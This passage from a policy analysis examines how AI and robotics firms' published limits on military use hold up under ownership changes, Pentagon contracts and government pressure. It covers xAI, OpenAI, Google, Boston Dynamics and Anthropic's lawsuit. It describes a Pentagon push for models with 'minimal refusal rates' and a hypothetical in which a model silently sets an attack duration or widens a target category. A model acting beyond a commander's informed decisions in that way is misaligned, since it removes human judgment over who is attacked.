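The narrower trigger is the change most relevant to military use. In December, xAI's example of a request needing extra safeguards was asking Grok to act as "an agent or tool of mass violence". A request to plan a large conventional attack might have met that description. The June example is about making chemical warfare agents, and a request to plan an attack with ordinary bombs would not trigger the rule. There is no evidence that xAI made the change to benefit the Pentagon, which the December exception for trusted customers could probably have covered anyway.

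Regulation seems to explain parts of the revision better than SpaceX or its shareholders do. The June framework takes its risk categories from a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, including a new one for models that manipulate people on a large scale. It commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also treats cyberattacks as a core risk, whereas in December xAI had relied mostly on Grok generally refusing criminal requests. California's law had already influenced the framework before the purchase. The August 2025 version concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people, and the December version adopted the state's figure of more than 50. However, regulation does not obviously explain why xAI removed the numerical limits.

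### Grok's move to the Pentagon

xAI's military business began before SpaceX bought it. The company won one of the Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts in 2025, and in December of that year it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. In January, Hegseth thanked Musk and announced that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The launch finally came on 31 August, alongside ChatGPT's. Officials had originally planned to offer Claude too, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, recalls, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

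Between the December agreement and the launch, the military version of Grok changed hands within Musk's businesses. SpaceX moved it under Starshield, the brand it uses for government satellite services. The War Department called the product "xAI for Government" in its release on the agreement and "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" in its release on the launch.

The Pentagon mostly advertised Grok on GenAI.mil for routine office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, quotes examples such as market research for equipment buyers and supply-chain management for logistics staff, though the announcement also promised faster and more precise missions. The platform already had 1.7 million users before Grok arrived, and it handles sensitive but unclassified information. None of the advertised office work would breach xAI's usage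 policy, or even a much stricter one. Grok's launch on the platform is therefore evidence of a closer relationship with the military, but not of a broken promise about weapons.

### Musk's signatures

Musk has made stronger promises than his company has. In 2017 he was among more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed an open letter asking the United Nations to protect people from autonomous weapons. The signatories' companies were listed beside their names, but the signatories were asking governments to act and did not commit their companies to anything. In the 2018 pledge, Musk went further and promised not to support such weapons himself.

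Musk ruled out autonomous weapons in a pledge he signed five years before starting xAI. His signature does not automatically bind the company, which never ruled them out itself, but he controls what it sells. His companies have agreed to supply Grok for any lawful use and have taken part in a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms.

Since October 2026 Musk has also advised the Pentagon on what to build. Hegseth made him a co-director of Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, with Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The co-directors must identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them (Stanciuc, *Project Meridian*, 2026). Hegseth's memo lists AI and autonomy among the fields that will change how wars are fought. The findings are due by 28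 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.

Whether this breaks Musk's pledge depends on what he recommends. The directors could advise against letting machines choose human targets, but that seems unlikely given that Hegseth announced the study alongside the new Autonomous Warfare Command (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Elon Musk joins Pentagon project to study the future of warfare*, 2026). If Meridian proposes weapons that select and attack people by themselves, Musk will have supported their development in the ordinary sense of the word. If it does so only in the classified annex, the public may never find out.

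Turse (2026) objects to the arrangement for a different reason, arguing in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Meridian creates conflicts of interest by letting defence contractors plan the military's future. SpaceX could sell the Pentagon what Musk has advised it to buy. A personal pledge offers little protection when keeping it would mean advising a customer not to buy one's own products.

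### Boston Dynamics under three owners

The robotics maker Boston Dynamics has had three owners since 2013, and its published limits became stricter over that time. For its first two decades, it relied largely on Pentagon research funding. One of its best-known machines, BigDog, was a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' equipment over rough ground.

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, a few weeks before it bought DeepMind. It said it would honour Boston Dynamics' existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. Google was more reluctant to work with armed forces than the company it had bought.

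SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in 2017. Two years later the company began leasing out Spot, a dog-sized robot, on terms that forbade customers to harm or intimidate people with it, which made the limit a contract term as well as a public principle. In 2021 an art collective fixed a paintball gun to a Spot and let people fire it over the internet, and Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt. That spring French officer cadets took a Spot on combat exercises. The company did not object in principle, because it considered keeping soldiers out of danger a legitimate use.

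Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, took control of Boston Dynamics in June 2021. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other firms published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. They promised not to put weapons on their mobile robots or help others do so, to review customers' intended uses where possible, and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm.

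The letter is stricter than the 2018 pledge in that it covers any weapon on such a robot, including a rifle that a soldier fires by remote control. But the signatories did not promise to refuse military customers, and they said they did not object to existing technologies that nations use for defence. An army can still buy a Spot to inspect a suspected bomb, though it is less clear whether the letter rules out using one to find targets for artillery.

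Boston Dynamics is not known to have withdrawn from the letter or sold an armed robot, though it had some commercial incentive to do so. Its rival Ghost Robotics never signed, and by 2021 a partner had shown one of Ghost's robot dogs with a rifle on its back. LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms maker, later bought a majority of Ghost.

The promise does not cover the rest of Hyundai's group. Hyundai Rotem, an affiliate that did not sign the letter, builds tanks and has displayed uncrewed vehicles with remotely operated guns. Hyundai could have Rotem make an armed walking robot without breaking Boston Dynamics' promise, though using Boston Dynamics' software would break the promise not to help others do so.

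### Clearpath and Open Robotics

Clearpath Robotics announced in August 2014 that it would not build killer robots, and it is usually described as the first company to do so. Ryan Gariepy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, acknowledged that Clearpath worked with the Canadian and other armed forces and intended to continue. He expected the company to lose some business because of the decision. Clearpath also signed the 2018 pledge and the 2022 letter before it changed owner.

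Rockwell Automation, an American supplier of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in October 2023, mainly for OTTO Motors, the division whose vehicles carry materials around factories. Rockwell did not sign the 2022 letter, and Clearpath's earlier promises did not automatically become Rockwell's. There is no public report that Rockwell has repudiated those promises or that Clearpath has built an armed robot since the sale. But a seller of factory vehicles had no obvious use for an armed robot, so this is weaker evidence that pledges survive a change of owner than Boston Dynamics' record is.

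Open Robotics is a more unusual case because the signatory split in two. The name covered a non-profit foundation and several commercial companies. The foundation oversees the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used free software for building robots, and the companies employed most of the ROS developers. In December 2022, two months after the open letter, Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the commercial companies. The foundation stayed independent and kept control of ROS.

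It is unclear who inherited the promise. The foundation still has the name and the software, but many of the people who wrote that software went to Intrinsic, which had not signed. Open Robotics could not have kept ROS out of weapons anyway, because open-source licences let anyone use the software for any purpose. The US Army has supported a military version. The signatories' promise not to arm "the software we develop" could govern what Open Robotics' own staff worked on, but not what other people did with the code.

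### How an owner changes a principle

An owner can openly replace the wording, as Google did with its AI principles in 2025 and xAI did with its safety framework in 2026. This is the easiest change to detect, because anyone who kept the old text can compare it with the new one. It is also the only change that requires the company to write new text, which critics can quote.

A company can move a product outside a pledge without rewriting the pledge. When SpaceX sold Grok to the Pentagon as part of Starshield, the contract carried a different brand from xAI's original policies. Rockwell or Hyundai could do something similar by passing a subsidiary's technology to a division that never signed a pledge. A pledge covers such transfers only if it names the technology as well as the company, as DeepMind's sale agreement reportedly did.

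Sometimes the customer changes while the product and the policy stay the same. xAI's rules were written for people who might use a chatbot to poison someone or spy on an ex-partner, and they make little sense for an intelligence agency. Resale has a similar effect, because a maker can keep its promise when it sells a robot and a later owner can still arm it. In 2024 Chinese soldiers exercised with rifle-carrying robot dogs that appeared to be Unitree's. Unitree, which had signed the 2022 letter and had not been sold, replied that it did not supply the military.

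Finally, an owner can let a promise lapse without withdrawing it. This can happen when a subsidiary loses its name, its website moves, and the people who remember the promise leave. xAI has had two new names announced within a year, which makes its earlier commitments harder to trace but does not cancel them. The date on a policy can also be misleading. The usage policy dated 14 August 2026 uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk did not announce until 4 October, so somebody edited the page after its stated date.

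Owners can use the same powers to tighten a limit. Google reduced Boston Dynamics' interest in military work, and Boston Dynamics wrote its strictest rules under SoftBank and Hyundai. It had a commercial reason to do so. The signatories of the 2022 letter argued that armed robots would damage public trust, and a firm that hopes to put walking robots in factories and public places would suffer if people associated them with guns. A company selling language models to the Pentagon in 2026 had a commercial incentive to loosen its limits.

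## Whether contract terms keep the published limits

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits more than the company's public summary suggests, and Google's contains limits that Google probably cannot enforce. Both findings rest on incomplete texts. OpenAI has published only a few paragraphs of its agreement, the public knows Google's terms only from a leak, and the government has blacked out much of what it released.

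### The four agreements of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The public learned more in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers.

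*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". So Anthropic, like the others, had agreed to help with combat as well as administrative work, which fits Amodei's later statement that he objected to only two uses.

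Each agreement also provides for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other. The developers were to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of their own next models, so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. Her concern is reasonable, though independent assessors would still need the developers' help with models that nobody else has seen.

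Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The stated purposes are broad enough to include targeting, but they do not establish which systems the companies built, and heavy redactions make that hard to find out. By September, OpenAI's was the only classified-network contract the government had released, so outsiders could not compare it with the other companies' equivalents.

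HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million, although the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under it. According to the database, the Pentagon awarded the agreement in June 2025, a month before the joint announcement, and later extended it by a year, to June 2027.

### OpenAI's earlier defence work

In December 2024 OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril announced a partnership, which was OpenAI's first prominent weapons-related project. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about hostile drones, so that American air defences could detect and assess an attack faster. Earlier that year OpenAI had dropped a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy but kept its ban on developing weapons.

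A model that helps a defence system shoot down a drone is arguably part of a weapon, even if nobody is aboard the drone. The companies presented the work as protecting troops, and many people who oppose autonomous weapons would accept it on that basis. But OpenAI's ban on weapons development made no exception for defensive weapons. OpenAI was interpreting the rule loosely before it had a large Pentagon contract.

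TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that when OpenAI won the 2025 agreement, it said the Pentagon would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. If that was accurate, the contract kept the published limit at first, because breaching the policy would also have breached the agreement. OpenAI also offered the Pentagon custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

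A dispute later arose over the custom models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated contract, P00003, that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". ChatGPT normally declines to rank targets for an air strike, so a model that rarely refused would lack a model-level restriction that the public version has.

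OpenAI replied that this was a draft from the Pentagon, that it had rejected the wording and that it had never agreed to such a term. There is evidence on both sides:

- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received carried a draft mark.
- A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.
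- A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and later said it was not the final one.
- The Pentagon stated that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one.

OpenAI's denial is categorical, and making it would be foolish if a signed copy could contradict it. The government promised to release the correct document but gave no date. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading for the section on Mission Models, but the government has redacted all the text beneath it. The Pentagon clearly asked for a model that seldom refuses, but how much of that it got is still uncertain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier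 models by September, though tuning a model for military work does not necessarily remove its refusals.

### The classified agreement and its amendment

OpenAI negotiated the February agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted that it was "rushed". On its website, OpenAI listed three red lines without exceptions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract terms published beneath them first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and then qualify each red line.

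OpenAI's surveillance terms improved after publication. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the phrase "private information" did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". The amendment of 2 March named purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

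This goes further than the law, but the amended clause prohibits only "intentional" surveillance. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) points out that the parties could disagree about information collected incidentally on Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it produces detailed profiles of 50 Americans. The analyst did not set out to watch them, so the Pentagon could say it had kept its promise. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, suggests defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable results like this one.

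### The autonomous weapons clause, word by word

The contract provides that OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The red line on the website does not include the word "independently" or this condition.

The published text does not define "direct". In ordinary English, a commander who tells a unit where to go and what to attack is directing it, even though the soldiers aim their own rifles. In that sense, a model that assigns targets to drones directs them. A narrower reading would cover only steering the weapon or triggering the attack. Neither reading clearly covers decision support, because when a model recommends a target to an officer, the officer still does the directing.

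The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If an officer approves a plan and the model carries it out over the next hour, it is debatable whether the model acts independently. OpenAI might say the model does so once it makes choices the officer did not foresee. The Pentagon could reply that the officer authorised the whole operation.

The contract cites Directive 3000.09, so "autonomous weapons" presumably has the directive's meaning, although the published terms do not state this. That definition excludes semi-autonomous weapons. If an operator chose the target, a model could therefore guide a missile to it without breaching the clause.

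The condition about human control matters most. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than human control. The Congressional Research Service has explained that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, and American diplomats have long resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in UN talks. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control over most autonomous weapons, in which case the ban would hardly ever apply. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because American policy has required human involvement in any decision to use them.

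Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They read the condition as cancelling the limit in the first half of the sentence, since the Pentagon may still do anything that law and its own policy allow. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who described the clause as essentially "all lawful use" with extra words.

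The clause also bars the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same laws and policies. For example, the Pentagon could not let a model approve a weapon in the directive's senior review. The clause does not require human approval for any additional decisions.

A contract limit that repeats existing law may give OpenAI a remedy even if it doesn't add to what the Pentagon must do. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, distinguishes what a restriction covers from whether it can be enforced. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of somebody else's constitutional rights, but if the contract repeats those rights, the company can claim that the government broke its agreement.

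### If the Pentagon changes its policy

OpenAI maintains that later changes to law or policy cannot loosen the contract's limits. Mulligan wrote that the company used "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The issue began to matter in practice in June 2026, when Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that OpenAI's reading is wrong because "lawful" normally means lawful at the time of the act. Parties who want to fix the law as it stood at signing add a "freezing clause", which is common in international investment agreements but very rare in American procurement. The published terms contain no such clause. They think a freezing clause might not work anyway, because the government cannot sign away its power to make law. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a 1911 Supreme Court case about a railway that had given a couple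 free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court ruled that the railway could not honour its promise.

Their argument from the wording is strong, but the case law they cite fits OpenAI's situation less well. In *Mottley*, a new law forbade what the contract promised. OpenAI is worried about the reverse, a new policy that permits what the contract forbids. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, and the government could keep such a promise without breaking any law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which they also cite, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could change banking rules but held the government liable for breaking its contracts with the banks. Tillipman therefore thinks that a properly drafted clause could hold the Pentagon to the older standards.

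OpenAI's best evidence that the rules are fixed is that the contract cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023. But that citation appears only in a sentence requiring the Pentagon to test that autonomous systems work as intended before it deploys them. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. So the published text is some evidence that the testing rules are fixed, but much weaker evidence that the rules on human control are.

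Even a complete freeze would preserve only the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous weapons after a senior review. It would protect OpenAI if the Pentagon abolished the review or the testing, but the clause would still be weaker than the ban published on the company's website.

### Who decides that someone has broken the terms

In practice, Pentagon officers interpret the limits first, when they use the system, and OpenAI can object only if it finds out. Under an ordinary procurement contract, a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working and claim money later. Tillipman explains that prototype agreements fall outside that procedure, so the parties have whatever rights they negotiated. OpenAI has not published its dispute terms or identified the type of contract it signed in February, although The Intercept's documents suggest it was an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement.

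OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. That would stop future misuse but not undo an attack that had already happened. OpenAI might also owe damages for terminating if a court later found that the Pentagon had acted within terms as vague as "independently direct". Tillipman adds that the government might not let a supplier leave during a war. The administration was reportedly ready to use its powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

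Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." This fits his deference to elected government, but it makes it hard to imagine OpenAI disputing a particular strike. To allege a breach, the company would have to argue that an operational decision broke the contract, and its customer considers such objections illegitimate.

### The principles of July 2026

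On 8 July OpenAI published new principles for national security work, after consulting staff and hiring David Kris, a national security lawyer, to help. The principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and to future contracts. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which introduced them, called the red lines "contractual restrictions" and repeated them without any qualifier, including "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

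OpenAI's principles are more permissive than its red lines. Under them, OpenAI will not support systems that select and engage targets by themselves "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". But appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration. The crew of a Harpy makes such decisions, yet the Pentagon's directive classes the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI calls the red lines and the principles consistent, but that can be true only if it defines "autonomous weapons systems" more narrowly than the Pentagon does.

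The principles are stricter on decision support than any of the contract terms OpenAI has published. They require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI promises to consider whether reviewers have enough time and understanding to disagree with a model's output. An officer who approves a target every few seconds would presumably fail this test. The principles do not rule out targeting, but they require "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate a large part of it.

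OpenAI, however, would do the scrutinising. In the principles, it promises "a set process" and a growing body of precedents, which it will share internally as far as secrecy allows. The principles do not give anyone outside OpenAI a way to challenge a decision, and they do not amend the Pentagon's contract. In a June reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) had made a similar claim about its ordinary rules. It wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national security decisions without appropriate human review, but it did not define "appropriate" there either.

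The July text brought OpenAI's published position closer to what the February contract already allowed. From the red lines alone, a reader would expect the company to stay out of autonomous weapons, but the principles suggest it would ask how much the human commander had decided in advance.

### A spoken order to a drone swarm

A Pentagon contest is a realistic test of these texts. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, offered $100 million in prizes for software called Orchestrator. According to NextGen Defense, Orchestrator must take voice or text commands and coordinate a fleet of drones in the air, on the ground and at sea. OpenAI joined two of the teams. People quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said its technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions. They said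 it would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. Because OpenAI is taking part through other companies, the limits in its own Pentagon agreement may not apply to the contest, though similar work could come under that agreement.

Suppose an officer tells a swarm of armed drones to search a valley and destroy any rocket launchers it finds. The model turns the order into coordinates for the valley, a category of target and permission to attack, and sends these to the drones. Software on one drone spots a vehicle, identifies it as a launcher and fires. The officer chose a type of target, not a particular vehicle, so the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

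OpenAI's model has directed that weapon in the everyday sense, because the drones act on its instructions, so the red line on the website seems to forbid this use. The contract probably allows it, however, because the officer gave the order, which lets the Pentagon deny that the model acted independently, and because no policy requires further human control if the swarm has passed its reviews and tests.

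Whether the order satisfies the July principles would depend on how the model translates it. The officer specified an area and a type of target but no time limit. The order could satisfy the principles if the software prompted the officer for a limit before launch. But if the model set a limit of six hours because that is how long the batteries last, and didn't tell the officer, no person made an informed decision about duration. The same problem arises if the model turns "rocket launcher" into a category that also includes lorries carrying pipes. Translating an order can therefore involve choosing who is attacked, even when the model never sees a picture of the target.

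If the officer had pointed to one launcher on a screen and ordered the swarm to hit it, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous and the clause would not have applied. The clause would apply most plausibly if the model stayed in contact with the drones and sent them after new targets without human approval. Even then, the Pentagon could argue that its policy did not require human control.

The Decoder reports that defence officials told Bloomberg they wanted to confine generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling how drones behave. This precaution is sensible but hard to maintain. DroneDJ (2026) points out that turning one order into coordinated action by dozens or hundreds of machines is far more complex than programming a fixed route. Software has to determine where each drone goes, and the language model's role moves further from translation as it takes on more of that work.

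### Cloud, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract's wording. It argues that other laboratories weakened their models' guardrails for national security customers and depended on usage policies, which a customer can ignore. OpenAI kept control of its safety stack, refused to supply "guardrails off" models, runs its models only in the cloud, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. On this basis, it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

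Tillipman (2026) thinks that OpenAI's control over where and how the model runs may restrict the Pentagon more than the explicit bans that Anthropic wanted. The argument is persuasive because a filter blocks a request before any harm occurs, whereas a contract claim comes months or years afterwards.

Critics dispute each part. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, as an edge device. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on a widely read blog, replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. Jamming makes remote control unreliable near the front, so a cloud model would have difficulty guiding drones throughout an attack. It could still give a swarm its orders before take-off, as in the valley example.

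The comparison with Anthropic is also doubtful, because OpenAI's safeguards were less new than it claimed. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's earlier deployment already had filters that could refuse or flag requests, engineers on site and written red lines. The post says these engineers could monitor queries, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in court that it cannot see how the military uses Claude. Perhaps they saw queries only while setting the system up.

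The expert consulted for the guest post doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive operations. OpenAI has not explained what those staff can see or whether they can stop anything. In February it claimed that its technical setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". In its July principles, it accepted that its view "may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) stated that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and offered $5 million in training, support and credits to the public bodies that do. A supplier can monitor its own product without overseeing the government, but OpenAI now claims less about what it can check than it did in February.

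Tillipman also asks which term takes precedence if a filter blocks a lawful use. The contract allows all lawful purposes, subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters. The published text does not settle this. Hegseth's January memorandum and Trump's June memorandum both favour the Pentagon, and the agency that buys for civilian departments has proposed a rule against models that refuse requests because of a supplier's own policies. Altman told staff he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds as if he was relying more on having the best product than on a contractual right.

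OpenAI's July announcement repeated the three red lines but did not mention full discretion over the safety stack. The omission may mean nothing, since the announcement was short. But much of the company's case depends on that discretion, and the February agreement predates Trump's order.

### Google's terms

Google's April 2026 agreement allows any lawful government purpose. According to the wording published by The Next Web, though, the Pentagon "should not" use the system in autonomous weapons, or to watch Americans on a mass scale, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon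 sign classified deal* reports that these terms come from an article in The Information that relied on an anonymous source, and that the full contract is classified.

Turner judged these restrictions weaker than OpenAI's because "should not" creates no binding duty. Contract drafters often use "should" for advice, whereas OpenAI's terms say "will not". Google also has no veto and no control over the filters, so it has no practical way to insist that the restrictions be followed.

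Google's sentence on weapons is broader in scope, though, than OpenAI's clause. It mentions target selection, which could include some decision support, and it does not depend on what Pentagon policy requires. If it were binding, it might restrict the Pentagon more than OpenAI's clause does. Google's wording on surveillance is plainly weaker. Read literally, it allows mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight, and it does not mention purchased data.

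Turner's overall judgement therefore seems right, but it depends heavily on OpenAI's filters. If the Pentagon can get those changed too, the two companies' positions on weapons are close. The table also includes the agreement Anthropic worked under before its dispute with the Pentagon.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | No blanket "any lawful use" term | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
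| Autonomous weapons | Reported ban on use without a person in the kill chain | System will not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | System should not be used for them, or for target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Reported ban on mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control; non-binding wording |
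| Filters | Anthropic ran filters, according to thezvi | OpenAI claims full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Main evidence | Company statements and outside accounts | Extracts published by OpenAI; redacted contract | Press reports based on a leak |

Anthropic's column is less certain than it looks. The company said publicly that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses, which is not quite the same as saying the contracts prohibited them. However, thezvi describes explicit prohibitions.

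Members of Congress have also had trouble seeing the terms. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Warren (2026) requested the full texts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed between February and May, and whether the Pentagon had made any company an offer that it withheld from Anthropic. An answer to the last question would show whether Anthropic could have kept its limits by accepting a version of OpenAI's deal.

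## Whether a developer can keep its limits when the government penalises refusal

After Anthropic refused the kind of terms that OpenAI and Google accepted, the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor. Anthropic sued, and both sides' court filings make this the best-documented test of a developer's limits on military use.

### What Anthropic had already allowed

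US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of partners such as Palantir. Those partners agreed to a looser usage policy than ordinary customers do. By January 2026 this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout.

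Anthropic also had less control over Claude Gov than over its commercial models, whose safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. On Claude Gov, a monitor recorded risk scores for prompts, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. This conflicts with thezvi's description of filters that could refuse requests, unless he was describing an earlier set-up. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic could not technically enforce, so it relied on the military and its contractors to obey them.

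None of this worried the Pentagon at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the 2025 prototype agreement. Government lawyers later emphasised a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

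### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei's emails presented the limits mainly as advice about the product, based on knowing "how these particular models behave". Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

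Michael's most specific complaint was that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, he had reason to object, because an officer with 90 seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the company to answer the phone. But he later described this offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". That overstates it, because the call would only have been needed for uses that the contract already ruled out.

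Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that other suppliers had never raised them. The government did not dispute this account. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

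At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth issued his own order about an hour later. The formal designations came the next week under two different laws.

| Measure | What it did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out | Judge Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
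| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2010 law, section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in the department's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

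Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here." On 2 March, he had written a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The two sides may therefore have been close to a compromise, though Michael's comment does not show which side had moved.

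### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The first, in federal court in San Francisco, challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

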